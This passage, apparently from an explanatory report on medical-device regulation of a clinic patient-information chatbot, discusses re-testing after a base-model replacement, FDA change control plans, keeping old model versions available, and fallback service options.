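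| The provider replaces the base model | Hazard table, patients' questions and checks on ordinary code | Every count of clean chats, and tests of the second model on the new model's mistakes |

The first row may look excessive for a 41st clinic that uses the same leaflet. A smaller test should be enough if the supplier can show that the new clinic's patients resemble those of the other 40. EASA's example, by contrast, is a function that moves to another airport, where the runways and surroundings differ.

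In the United States, a company can ask the FDA to authorise some changes to a device in advance, as UpDoc's maker did. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes each change, sets out the tests the new version must pass and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

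If the assistant were a medical device, a plan to replace the base model would be fairly easy to write for the version with 61 fixed texts. Patients could still receive only those texts, so the supplier would mainly have to show that the new model chooses among them at least as well as the old one. For the free-text version, the plan would have to describe a change whose contents the supplier doesn't know yet, and almost the whole safety case would depend on the tests. Requiring 6 million clean chats would meet the target, but the 40 clinics would again need 30 years to collect them.

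A plan agreed with the FDA also doesn't oblige the provider to keep the old model running. NASA expects projects to keep model versions separate, prepare for a change of provider and define how to return to an earlier version, which is possible only while that version is still available. A supplier that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely. One that rents a closed model needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the provider to give notice before withdrawing it. The supplier can also send the model the same few hundred questions every night, which may reveal an unannounced change.

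If the old model becomes unavailable before the new one has passed its tests, the clinics can keep the service open. They can show patients the titles of the 60 staff-written answers and the nurse's phone number, and let them choose for themselves.
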